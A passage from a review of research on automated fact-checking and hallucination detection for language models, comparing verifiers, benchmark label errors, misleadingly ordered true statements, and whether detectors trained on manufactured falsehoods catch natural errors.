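With the specialists as auditors and a stronger verifier in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, the specialists corrected wrong verdicts on 22% of the hidden claims and changed right verdicts to wrong ones on 3%. They corrected none of the claims that both they and the verifier had got wrong (11% of the total), because only a disagreement triggers a review. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

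The researchers then compared several verifiers on 621 claims. SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from short search-engine snippets, while GPT-Researcher is a general research agent. The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the report for context, searches broadly and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks detailed questions about each document and searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

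The error rates below follow from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. "Unsupported" includes claims for which the evidence was inconclusive. Every verifier except the one in the last row used GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% | negligible |
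| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 23% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 24% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 12% | 38% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 20% | not reported |

SAFE and VeriScore were less accurate than accepting every claim, which would have scored about 61%. According to Huang and colleagues, snippet-based verifiers often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. This default rejects many falsehoods, but only because it rejects most claims. General research agents make the opposite mistake and accept a source on the same topic as support.

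DeepFact-Eval accepted about as many unsupported claims as the snippet-based verifiers but rejected far fewer supported ones. Checking claims in groups made it much cheaper, but false acceptances rose from 24% to 38% with groups of five. That increase accounts for almost all of the loss of quality, which the paper describes as minor.

These scores may favour DeepFact-Eval, because it was the challenger in two of the three rounds that revised the labels. When the specialists accepted its arguments, its verdicts became the labels.

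### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

In the workshop version of Chen and colleagues' study, entailment models let through the fewest inserted falsehoods. However, small classifiers have more trouble when a claim depends on several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general language models with MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check claims against documents. The study measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

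On claims about scientific abstracts, MiniCheck scored 89.8 and OpenAI's o1, given nine solved examples in its prompt, scored 93.2. The gap was wider on CoverBench, a collection of complex claims about material such as financial tables, where MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Training can narrow this gap. Adding synthetic claims that combine facts from several documents to another small model's training data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

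Larger models also miss some falsehoods of this kind. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims whose most prominent part is true. In one example, a clinical trial accepts only Japanese women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm. In the false claim, the cancer conditions are the same, but women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

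The researchers started from true claims about clinical trial reports, and about tables and charts from computer science papers. They made the false versions in five steps:

1. GPT-5-mini lists five facts stated directly in the evidence.
2. It writes three statements that each combine at least two of these facts, and three conclusions that each combine at least two of the statements.
3. It changes one statement or conclusion, for example by extending it to a wider group, and leaves the five facts alone.
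4. It writes a claim based on the changed version.
5. One of the researchers checks the claim and discards it if it is ambiguous or happens to be true.

Of 685 claims, 583 passed the check. The original datasets also contained ordinary false claims, which typically had a wrong number, a swapped label or a reversed trend. The table shows how often eight commercial models accepted the ordinary false claims (first figure in each cell) and the new ones (second figure).

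| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 11% | 7% → 9% | 8% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% → 15% | 8% → 18% | 16% → 27% |
| o4-mini | 9% → 23% | 12% → 23% | 12% → 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% → 27% | 19% → 33% | 41% → 49% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13% → 26% | 11% → 26% | 13% → 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% → 18% | 9% → 17% | 9% → 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 14% | 8% → 11% | 5% → 17% |
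| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% → 15% | 10% → 13% | 9% → 14% |

All 24 comparisons point the same way, although with about 200 claims in each group, a gap of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. Among the open Qwen3 models tested, larger ones did better, but even the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 27% of the new claims about trials, compared with 6% of the ordinary ones. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style hardly changed the results.

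The models that accepted the fewest false claims also rejected many true ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 12% of the new false claims about charts but rejected 44% of the true ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 39% of the false claims and rejected 24% of the true ones.

Liu and colleagues think that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. This shortcut gives the right verdict on ordinary false claims, because their most prominent part is wrong, but it always gives the wrong verdict on the new claims. The models still rejected between 51% and 91% of the new claims, so they can't have been relying on the shortcut alone.

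To find out why models fail, the researchers gave them parts of the analysis used to write the claims. The five facts alone did not consistently help. Adding the statements that combine facts helped somewhat, and also adding the conclusions removed nearly all the errors on trials and tables. The researchers conclude that models can find the facts but can't reliably combine them. The last result is weak evidence for this, because the added material includes the original version of whatever the false claim changed.

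Some errors may not come from failing to combine facts. The claim about the breast cancer trial contradicts a single requirement, that only Japanese women are eligible. A model that accepts the claim may have missed that requirement.

Skipping parts of a claim is not the whole problem, because instructing a model to check every part does not solve it. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of it, and in one version also told it to list the claim's parts first. The model then accepted fewer false claims but rejected more true ones. Its error rates moved along a trade-off curve that also passed through Claude Sonnet 4.5's results, which suggests that the two models differ mainly in strictness. Training Qwen3-8B on claims of the new kind also made it reject more claims in general, without improving its reasoning.

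Rewording a claim can also change a fact-checking system's verdict, even if the meaning stays the same.

### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting a text into claims can remove an error that lies in how the claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent. She leaves him and later goes out with John. If the outing with John comes first, the same events suggest that it provoked Mike's violence.

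The MontageLie test is built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, which the researchers shuffled. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as the next thing to happen. Two people checked 50 summaries and found that nearly all the rewritten versions kept the events but changed the meaning.

The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. For $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

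$$D = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The easiest level reverses 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverses 5% to 15%. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them and gives a $D$ of 0.1, which belongs to the hardest level.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method that takes order into account. DoveScore separates events from lasting attributes, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. It checks each fact against the source and then compares the order of the events in the two texts. The score is

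$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and attributes that the source supports, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the degree of shuffling.

The table shows how well different methods ranked accurate summaries above misleading ones. The AUROC here refers to whole summaries, not single claims.

| Method | What it checks | Average AUROC | Easiest level | Hardest level |
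|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Separate facts | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SummaC-Conv | Separate sentences | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Separate facts and their order | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, did no better than chance at telling accurate summaries from shuffled versions, because both contain the same facts. The result would change if the step that splits a summary into claims kept the order of events. For example, it is true that Eiffel designed the frame of the Statue of Liberty, but an ordinary verifier could reject the false claim that he designed it after the Eiffel Tower opened.

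DoveScore was barely better than asking the same model about the whole summary. One reason may be that a small mistake in checking facts can change the score more than a small error in the order of events. Suppose a summary has five events and five attributes, all correct, and a misleading version swaps two neighbouring events. The accurate version should score 1 and the misleading one 0.95. But if the method wrongly rejects one event in the accurate version, that version scores 0.90 and ranks below the misleading one.

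The language models in this test were all older or fairly small, and current ones may be better at reading a whole summary. That wouldn't help a method that judges facts separately, because separating the facts discards their order.

### When the labels are wrong

A test can wrongly record a false acceptance when a verifier accepts a claim that is actually supported. Seo and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, after using a language model to remove statements too vague to verify.

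Four language models judged every item. An item went to two human annotators if at least one model disagreed with the original label and three other model judges found that model's reasoning complete, coherent and sound. The annotators checked 344 items and found 117 mislabelled (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). In the remaining 68, the model that disagreed with the label was wrong.

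One ambiguous item depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. A model treated both as names for Manchester United and accepted the statement, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might reject it. The ambiguity in other items came from rounding, vague wording or missing context.

The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. This reduced the number of items labelled "unsupported" from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled "supported" from 872 to 897. Many of the supposed falsehoods were therefore either supported or debatable.

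The study tested 13 verifiers but compared rankings for only the nine that had not helped to find the errors. After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while three larger models each moved up one place, o1 to second and two open reasoning models to third and fourth. The other five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in first, kept their places. MiniCheck had led o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 before the corrections, but o1 led by 85.4 to 81.2 afterwards.

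The procedure may favour large language models. People reviewed only the items where one of four such models had objected to the label and given convincing reasons, so corrections could only move labels towards the models' verdicts. If a label was wrong and all four models agreed with it, the mistake stayed. Leaving the four models out of the ranking doesn't completely solve this, because other large models may reason in similar ways. Seo and colleagues also warn that their combined figure of 16% doesn't apply to the original datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the items.

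Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets. Its accuracy was 84.6% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from language models. After reviewing the cases where it disagreed with the labels, they raised these estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. The revised estimates are probably a little high, because reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong.

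### How much work a refutation takes

Some falsehoods take a minute to refute, while others require information that isn't public. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rated how much effort it takes to refute false and misleading articles that seven language models wrote on 60 news topics. The table gives the five levels of effort, with invented examples.

| Level | Effort needed | Example |
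|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a minute | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 |
| 2 | A few public sources | The tower had more visitors in its second year than in its first |
| 3 | Hours of research or specialist reading | Most French engineers of the 1880s expected the tower to collapse |
| 4 | An expert or restricted data | An unpublished inspection found serious rust in one of the legs |
| 5 | Experts for several claims, some of which may be impossible to check | An article that combines the inspection with remarks from a private meeting |

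GPT-5.2 gave most of the ratings by reading the article without searching for evidence, so the ratings reflect how hard an article looks to check. They are somewhat related to actual difficulty, since articles with higher ratings tended to contain more claims for which a separate fact-checking agent found insufficient evidence.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average effort to check an article ranged from 48 to 79 for invented articles and from 39 to 68 for misleading rewrites of true ones, depending on how the researchers prompted the models. Rewrites may look easier to check because they keep many real names, institutions and facts. In one group of rewrites, the fact-checking agent found support for 82.7% of the claims, compared with about 96% in the original articles. Most of the claims a verifier checks in such a rewrite are true, so averaging over them would make the article look fairly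 reliable.

Checking an article with this agent cost about 18 cents on average, while writing one cost about 1.5 cents. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because the cost of writing ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. The cost of checking ranged only from about 15 to 22 cents, so the ratio is of little use for judging which model's falsehoods are hardest to refute.

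An inexpensive check can also be shallow. Checking a single claim from a research report with DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16, about six times what the agent cost for a whole news article, and DeepFact-Eval still accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

### Which falsehoods does evidence expose?

Evidence is most useful for rejecting claims that contradict a single accessible passage, such as claims with a wrong date, name or number. Verifiers still miss some of these falsehoods, and a long answer gives them more chances to do so.

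Evidence helps a verifier less when the prominent part of a claim is true and a less obvious part is wrong. Requiring support for every part catches more of these falsehoods, but it also rejects more true claims. If the error is in the order of true statements, a method that discards the order can't catch it, however good its sources are.

Other falsehoods don't contradict any evidence that a search can find. For example, there may be no record of Eiffel's opinion to check against a model's claim that he disliked the tower's final colour. A verifier that accepts only claims supported by its reference would reject this one, but it would also reject true claims that the reference omits, such as where Eiffel was born.

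## Do results on manufactured falsehoods hold for natural errors?

Results on manufactured falsehoods matter only if verifiers treat natural errors similarly. Some detectors trained or tuned on manufactured falsehoods also find natural errors, but often with more false alarms than in the original test. In some tests, a detector can also score well by recognising who wrote a text rather than judging whether it is true.

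### Natural, induced and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov sort tests into three kinds by how the errors in them arise. The table lists these kinds, with invented examples. Belikova and Rykov call the middle kind "semi-natural".

| Kind of error | How researchers obtain it | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model does its usual task, and people look for errors afterwards | A user asks for a biography of Eiffel, and the model writes 1887 | Error rates and types vary between models and tasks |
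| Induced | Researchers make errors more likely without asking for them | A model must give the tower's opening year after researchers remove it from the passage | The test contains too many errors of the type that the set-up provokes |
| Synthetic | Researchers write false claims or ask a model for them | A researcher asks for a slightly wrong opening year | The errors may carry traces of how they were made |

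Some tests induce errors by choosing questions instead of altering them. HaluEval-Wild, for example, consists of real user questions that are likely to make models fail.

Belikova and Rykov express a detector's score as a property of the detector and the test together:

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the detector and $B$ is the test. Each item has a question $x$, an answer $y$, the available evidence $E$ and a correct label $\ell$. The detector's verdict, converted to the test's format, is $\hat\ell$, and $\mu_B$ is the rule for scoring it. The test determines the mix of items, $D_B$, and everything else except the verdict.

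Suppose a detector rejects 99% of swapped answers and 60% of near misses. It would reject about 95% of a test's falsehoods if nine in ten were swapped answers, but about 64% if nine in ten were near misses. We can't predict how it would do on a model's natural errors from either figure unless we know which mix those errors resemble.

### One detector, four datasets

Sinha also tested the similarity-based detector on natural errors, again with its threshold set to catch about 95% of false answers. For comparison, the table includes its results on swapped answers and on HaluEval. Sinha calls HaluEval's errors "real", although ChatGPT was instructed to write them.

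| Dataset | Where the false answers came from | Kind of error | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Other questions' answers | Synthetic | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked for false answers | Synthetic | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models' ordinary output | Natural | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies | Natural | 50% |

Flagging 95% of answers at random would flag 95% of the faithful ones, so the detector was little or no better than chance on RAGTruth. The WikiBio figure is very rough because only about 19 of the 238 biographies were faithful.

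The detector's two results on natural errors fall between its two results on synthetic errors. The test with swapped answers greatly overestimates its performance on natural errors, while HaluEval gives a reasonable indication of its weak performance on RAGTruth. The plausibility of the falsehoods seems to have mattered more than whether they were produced on request.

ChatGPT's errors were harder to detect than GPT-3's, and Sinha concludes from this that training models on human feedback makes their errors harder to detect. But GPT-3 made its errors unprompted, while ChatGPT was asked to make them, so the difference could also come from how the errors were produced. On RAGTruth, the share of faithful answers flagged ranged only from 86% to 89% across model developers.

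On HaluEval, the GPT-4o-mini judge did much better than the similarity detector. The judge caught 67% of the false answers with 7% false alarms. Sinha estimates that the detector would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers at a threshold that caught the same share of false ones. The paper reports the judge's results only for HaluEval, so they don't show how well it detects natural errors.

Embeddings can also do very well on HaluEval. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 for the similarity between question and answer. Sinha compared the answer with the source document instead, so two detectors built on embeddings can get opposite results on the same dataset.

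Marín then tested whether this success carried over to other false answers. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, inventing an answer when they didn't know. The questions covered nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. Marín counted a falsehood as detected if the right answer was more similar to the question than the false one was, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover four embedding models.

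| Source of the false answers | Falsehoods detected |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for false answers | 73–76% |
| A person guessing | 69–78% |

Marín suggests that detectors do well on HaluEval because text written under an instruction to be false shows traces of that instruction. The middle row is evidence against this, since Claude also wrote its false answers on instruction and they were about as hard to detect as the person's. The cause is more likely something particular to HaluEval, such as its questions or the form of its answers.

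The detection rate for the person's guesses was 88% in fields where wrong answers tended to bring in words from other topics and 57% in fields where answers follow a template. For example, when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person described the repair of misfolded proteins. When asked about a database command, they described the wrong operation but kept the usual form of such an explanation. A wrong year in an otherwise normal sentence about the Eiffel Tower should be closer to the database case.

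### When the style gives the answer away

Suppose a test takes its true claims about the Eiffel Tower from an encyclopedia and its false ones from a chatbot. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising the chatbot's style, but it would then reject every claim in a chatbot's answers, true or false. This problem is called an authorship confound, because who wrote a claim in the test predicts whether it is true.

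In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and had language models rewrite them with errors. The dataset also includes synthetic speech and transcripts, but they tested authorship only on written Russian.

The researchers trained two classifiers, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to tell the original articles from the altered ones. The classifiers received one article at a time, with no source to check it against. People wrote every true article in the training data, and a model wrote every false one.

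To separate the effect of truth from that of authorship, the researchers added the two missing combinations, which were false news items written by people and true articles written by a model. A fact-checking organisation supplied 290 false items. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had also written the false Russian articles, rewrote 290 true articles with instructions not to change any facts. The table shows how often each classifier flagged an article as false.

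| Article | Flagged by ReMBERT | Flagged by mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| True, rewritten by Gemini | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, rewritten by Gemini | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged all of Gemini's faithful rewrites, so it couldn't distinguish true from false machine-written text at all. mDeBERTa could to some extent, but it still flagged more than half of the faithful rewrites. Some of those flags may have been correct, if Gemini introduced errors despite its instructions.

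Only the last two rows are relevant to checking a model's output, because a model wrote all of the text in them. If 30% of such articles were false, about 40% of the articles mDeBERTa flagged would be false, compared with 30% of articles picked at random.

The high detection rates for false news written by people are some evidence of transfer, but the classifiers may have relied on cues other than falsehood. On Russian and Kazakh text, they did at least as well on these items as on the synthetic test. Of the 290 false items, people had written 225 in Russian and 65 in Kazakh, and Google Translate produced the versions in the other language. Machine style therefore can't explain most of the detections in Russian. In Kazakh, most of the false items were machine translations while the true articles were untranslated, so the classifiers may have picked up traces of translation. The false items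 also came from claims and articles that fact-checkers had picked out, while the true ones came from established news sites, so the two groups differed in source and tone. Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have used such differences.

Style can help distinguish true answers from false ones even when similar authors wrote both. The TruthfulQA question set pairs truthful answers with common misconceptions. A classifier that Marín trained on embeddings of these answers reached an AUROC of 0.731. The truthful answers tend to be longer and more cautious, and Marín thinks the classifier learned this difference. An entailment model scored 0.311, well below chance, apparently because the confident wording of the misconceptions raised their scores.

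A fairer test would have the same model write the true and false versions at similar lengths. Faithful rewrites are a useful control because a detector that flags them is responding to the rewriting. Chen and colleagues' test of conformal filtering avoids the most obvious form of this problem because gpt-5-nano worded both the true claims and the inserted falsehoods.

### Training on inserted errors, testing on genuine ones

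*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from manufactured to natural errors using peer reviews of conference submissions. A language model inserted errors into human-written reviews, for example by changing a number or claiming that a comparison was missing. A check then discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to detect these errors in reviews from the ICLR conference, then tested it on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. Two experts had compared these reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 genuine errors. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

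| Detector | Genuine errors found | Other reviews flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without this training | 19 of 20 | 29.5% | 337 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without this training | 17 of 20 | 0.3% | 3 | 85% |

Someone using the trained detector would have to read 272 of the 1,161 reviews to find the 20 errors, or about 14 reviews per error. Claude would have missed three of the errors but raised only three false alarms, so using the detector to catch those three would mean checking about 250 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is.

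The trained model found all 20 errors, but with so few errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. The untrained model also found 19, so training on inserted errors doesn't explain most of the detections. The clearer benefit of training was that it reduced false alarms by a quarter.

Results on inserted errors alone would have made Lin and colleagues' model look more reliable than it was. They trained it on ICLR reviews and tested it on NeurIPS reviews, half of which contained inserted errors. In that test, 87% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 13% of the unaltered reviews. On genuine reviews, this rate rose to 22%.

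The share of correct flags fell much more, from 87% to 7%, mainly because genuine errors are rare. Fewer than 2% of real reviews contained an error, so only about 10% of flags would have been correct even if the detector had kept its error rates from the synthetic test.

One reason for the extra false alarms may be that the synthetic test used unusually reliable reviews. The researchers had kept only reviews whose main points matched the conference's summary of all the reviews. The detector also flagged some reviewers for repeating exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing, although they had quoted it correctly.

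In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 of the detector's flags from a larger set of 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%) as genuine errors, close to the 7% in the smaller set.

The authorship confound applies to the training data here too, because a model wrote the altered sentences and people wrote the rest. When the researchers had two other models insert errors as a test, the detector's F1 for finding them changed by only about 0.01 to 0.02, so it hadn't simply learned one model's style. It could still have learned a style that all three models share, and testing it on faithful rewrites by a model would have revealed this. The result on genuine reviews is better evidence that it learned more than style, since reviewers presumably made these errors in their own words.

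However, human reviewers made the genuine errors in this test. The results show that training on inserted errors can help a detector find natural ones, but they don't show how well it would find the errors a language model makes when writing a review.

### Errors in real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used errors that models made in conversations with real users. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from a public collection recorded between April and August 2023, with replies from 25 models. Each conversation has two questions and two responses, and people checked all 800 responses.

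The researchers found errors in 251 responses, or 31.4%, but they defined errors broadly. Only 157 responses, about a fifth of the total, conflicted with known facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request, and 9 were inconsistent with themselves or the conversation. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. The researchers counted this response as a hallucination because it didn't answer the question, although a fact-checker might find nothing false in it.

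Six open models then judged the responses without any reference text. The table shows results for four of the models, with error rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | F1 | Responses with errors accepted | Responses without errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.639 | 35% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.617 | 28% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.508 | 54% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.385 | 72% | 8% |

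Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.478. Llama-3.3-70B did only slightly better, and Mistral-7B did worse. Deleting every response that Qwen3-32B rejected would be a useful improvement, but about 16% of the remaining responses would still contain errors, compared with 31% before.

A majority vote among several models didn't beat Qwen3-32B alone. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing the models the earlier part of the conversation usually lowered their F1 slightly.

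Human annotators also disagreed about what counted as an error. Three of them labelled the first 200 conversations, and scoring each against another gave an average F1 of 0.738. Qwen3-32B's F1 of 0.639 therefore looks less poor than it would against a perfect 1. A single annotator labelled the other 200, so there is no measure of agreement for those.

The conversations are real, but they are not a random sample of what people ask. They include only English conversations of a certain form and exclude groups that mostly involved stories or code. The models that wrote the responses are also several generations old, so the 31.4% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

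Ren and colleagues argue that falsehoods written on request differ from the errors users encounter. This is plausible, but they didn't also test their six models on manufactured falsehoods. The models' low scores on natural errors show that these errors are hard for them to detect, but don't show whether they are harder to detect than manufactured ones.

### Could enough labelled falsehoods make detection reliable?

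Training detectors on enough manufactured falsehoods might enable them to catch natural errors too. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems to support this for an idealised detector that has to decide whether a model ever produces a false statement.

Let $K$ be the set of all true statements and $G$ the set of all statements the model can produce. The detector doesn't know $K$, but it knows a list of possible candidates, which may be infinite. At each step it receives one true statement and can ask whether particular statements belong to $G$. It then guesses whether

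$$G \subseteq K$$

which means that everything the model can produce is true. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that success with only true examples is possible exactly when a learner could work out $K$ from the same examples. Earlier work had shown that a learner cannot do this for most collections of candidates.

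A simple case with whole numbers shows why. Suppose the true "statements" are either the numbers from 1 up to some unknown limit or all whole numbers, and the model can produce every whole number. The detector sees 1 over and over. If the limit is 1, the model produces falsehoods, so the detector must eventually flag it. Then 2 appears, and the process repeats. If this continues forever, every whole number turns out to be true, but the detector has wrongly flagged the model infinitely many times.

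The paper's example doesn't show this difficulty. Its true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and the smallest multiple, which is the number itself, eventually appears among the examples.

Detection becomes possible for any countable collection of candidates if the detector receives every possible statement in turn, each correctly labelled true or false. For each statement labelled false, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887", the detector only has to check whether the model can produce it. This works because any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear in the list.

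The proof therefore assumes a list that eventually includes every false statement, with no wrong labels and no limit on time or computation. It also leaves out prompts, and nothing indicates when the detector's guesses have become reliable. Karbasi and colleagues chose these generous conditions to strengthen the impossibility result, since a task that is impossible under ideal conditions should be no easier in practice. But they weaken the positive result, because no real detector operates under such conditions.

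They conclude that labelled false examples are essential, and see this as support for training on human feedback. But their theorem doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on thousands of manufactured errors will catch a particular model's errors if those weren't in the training set.
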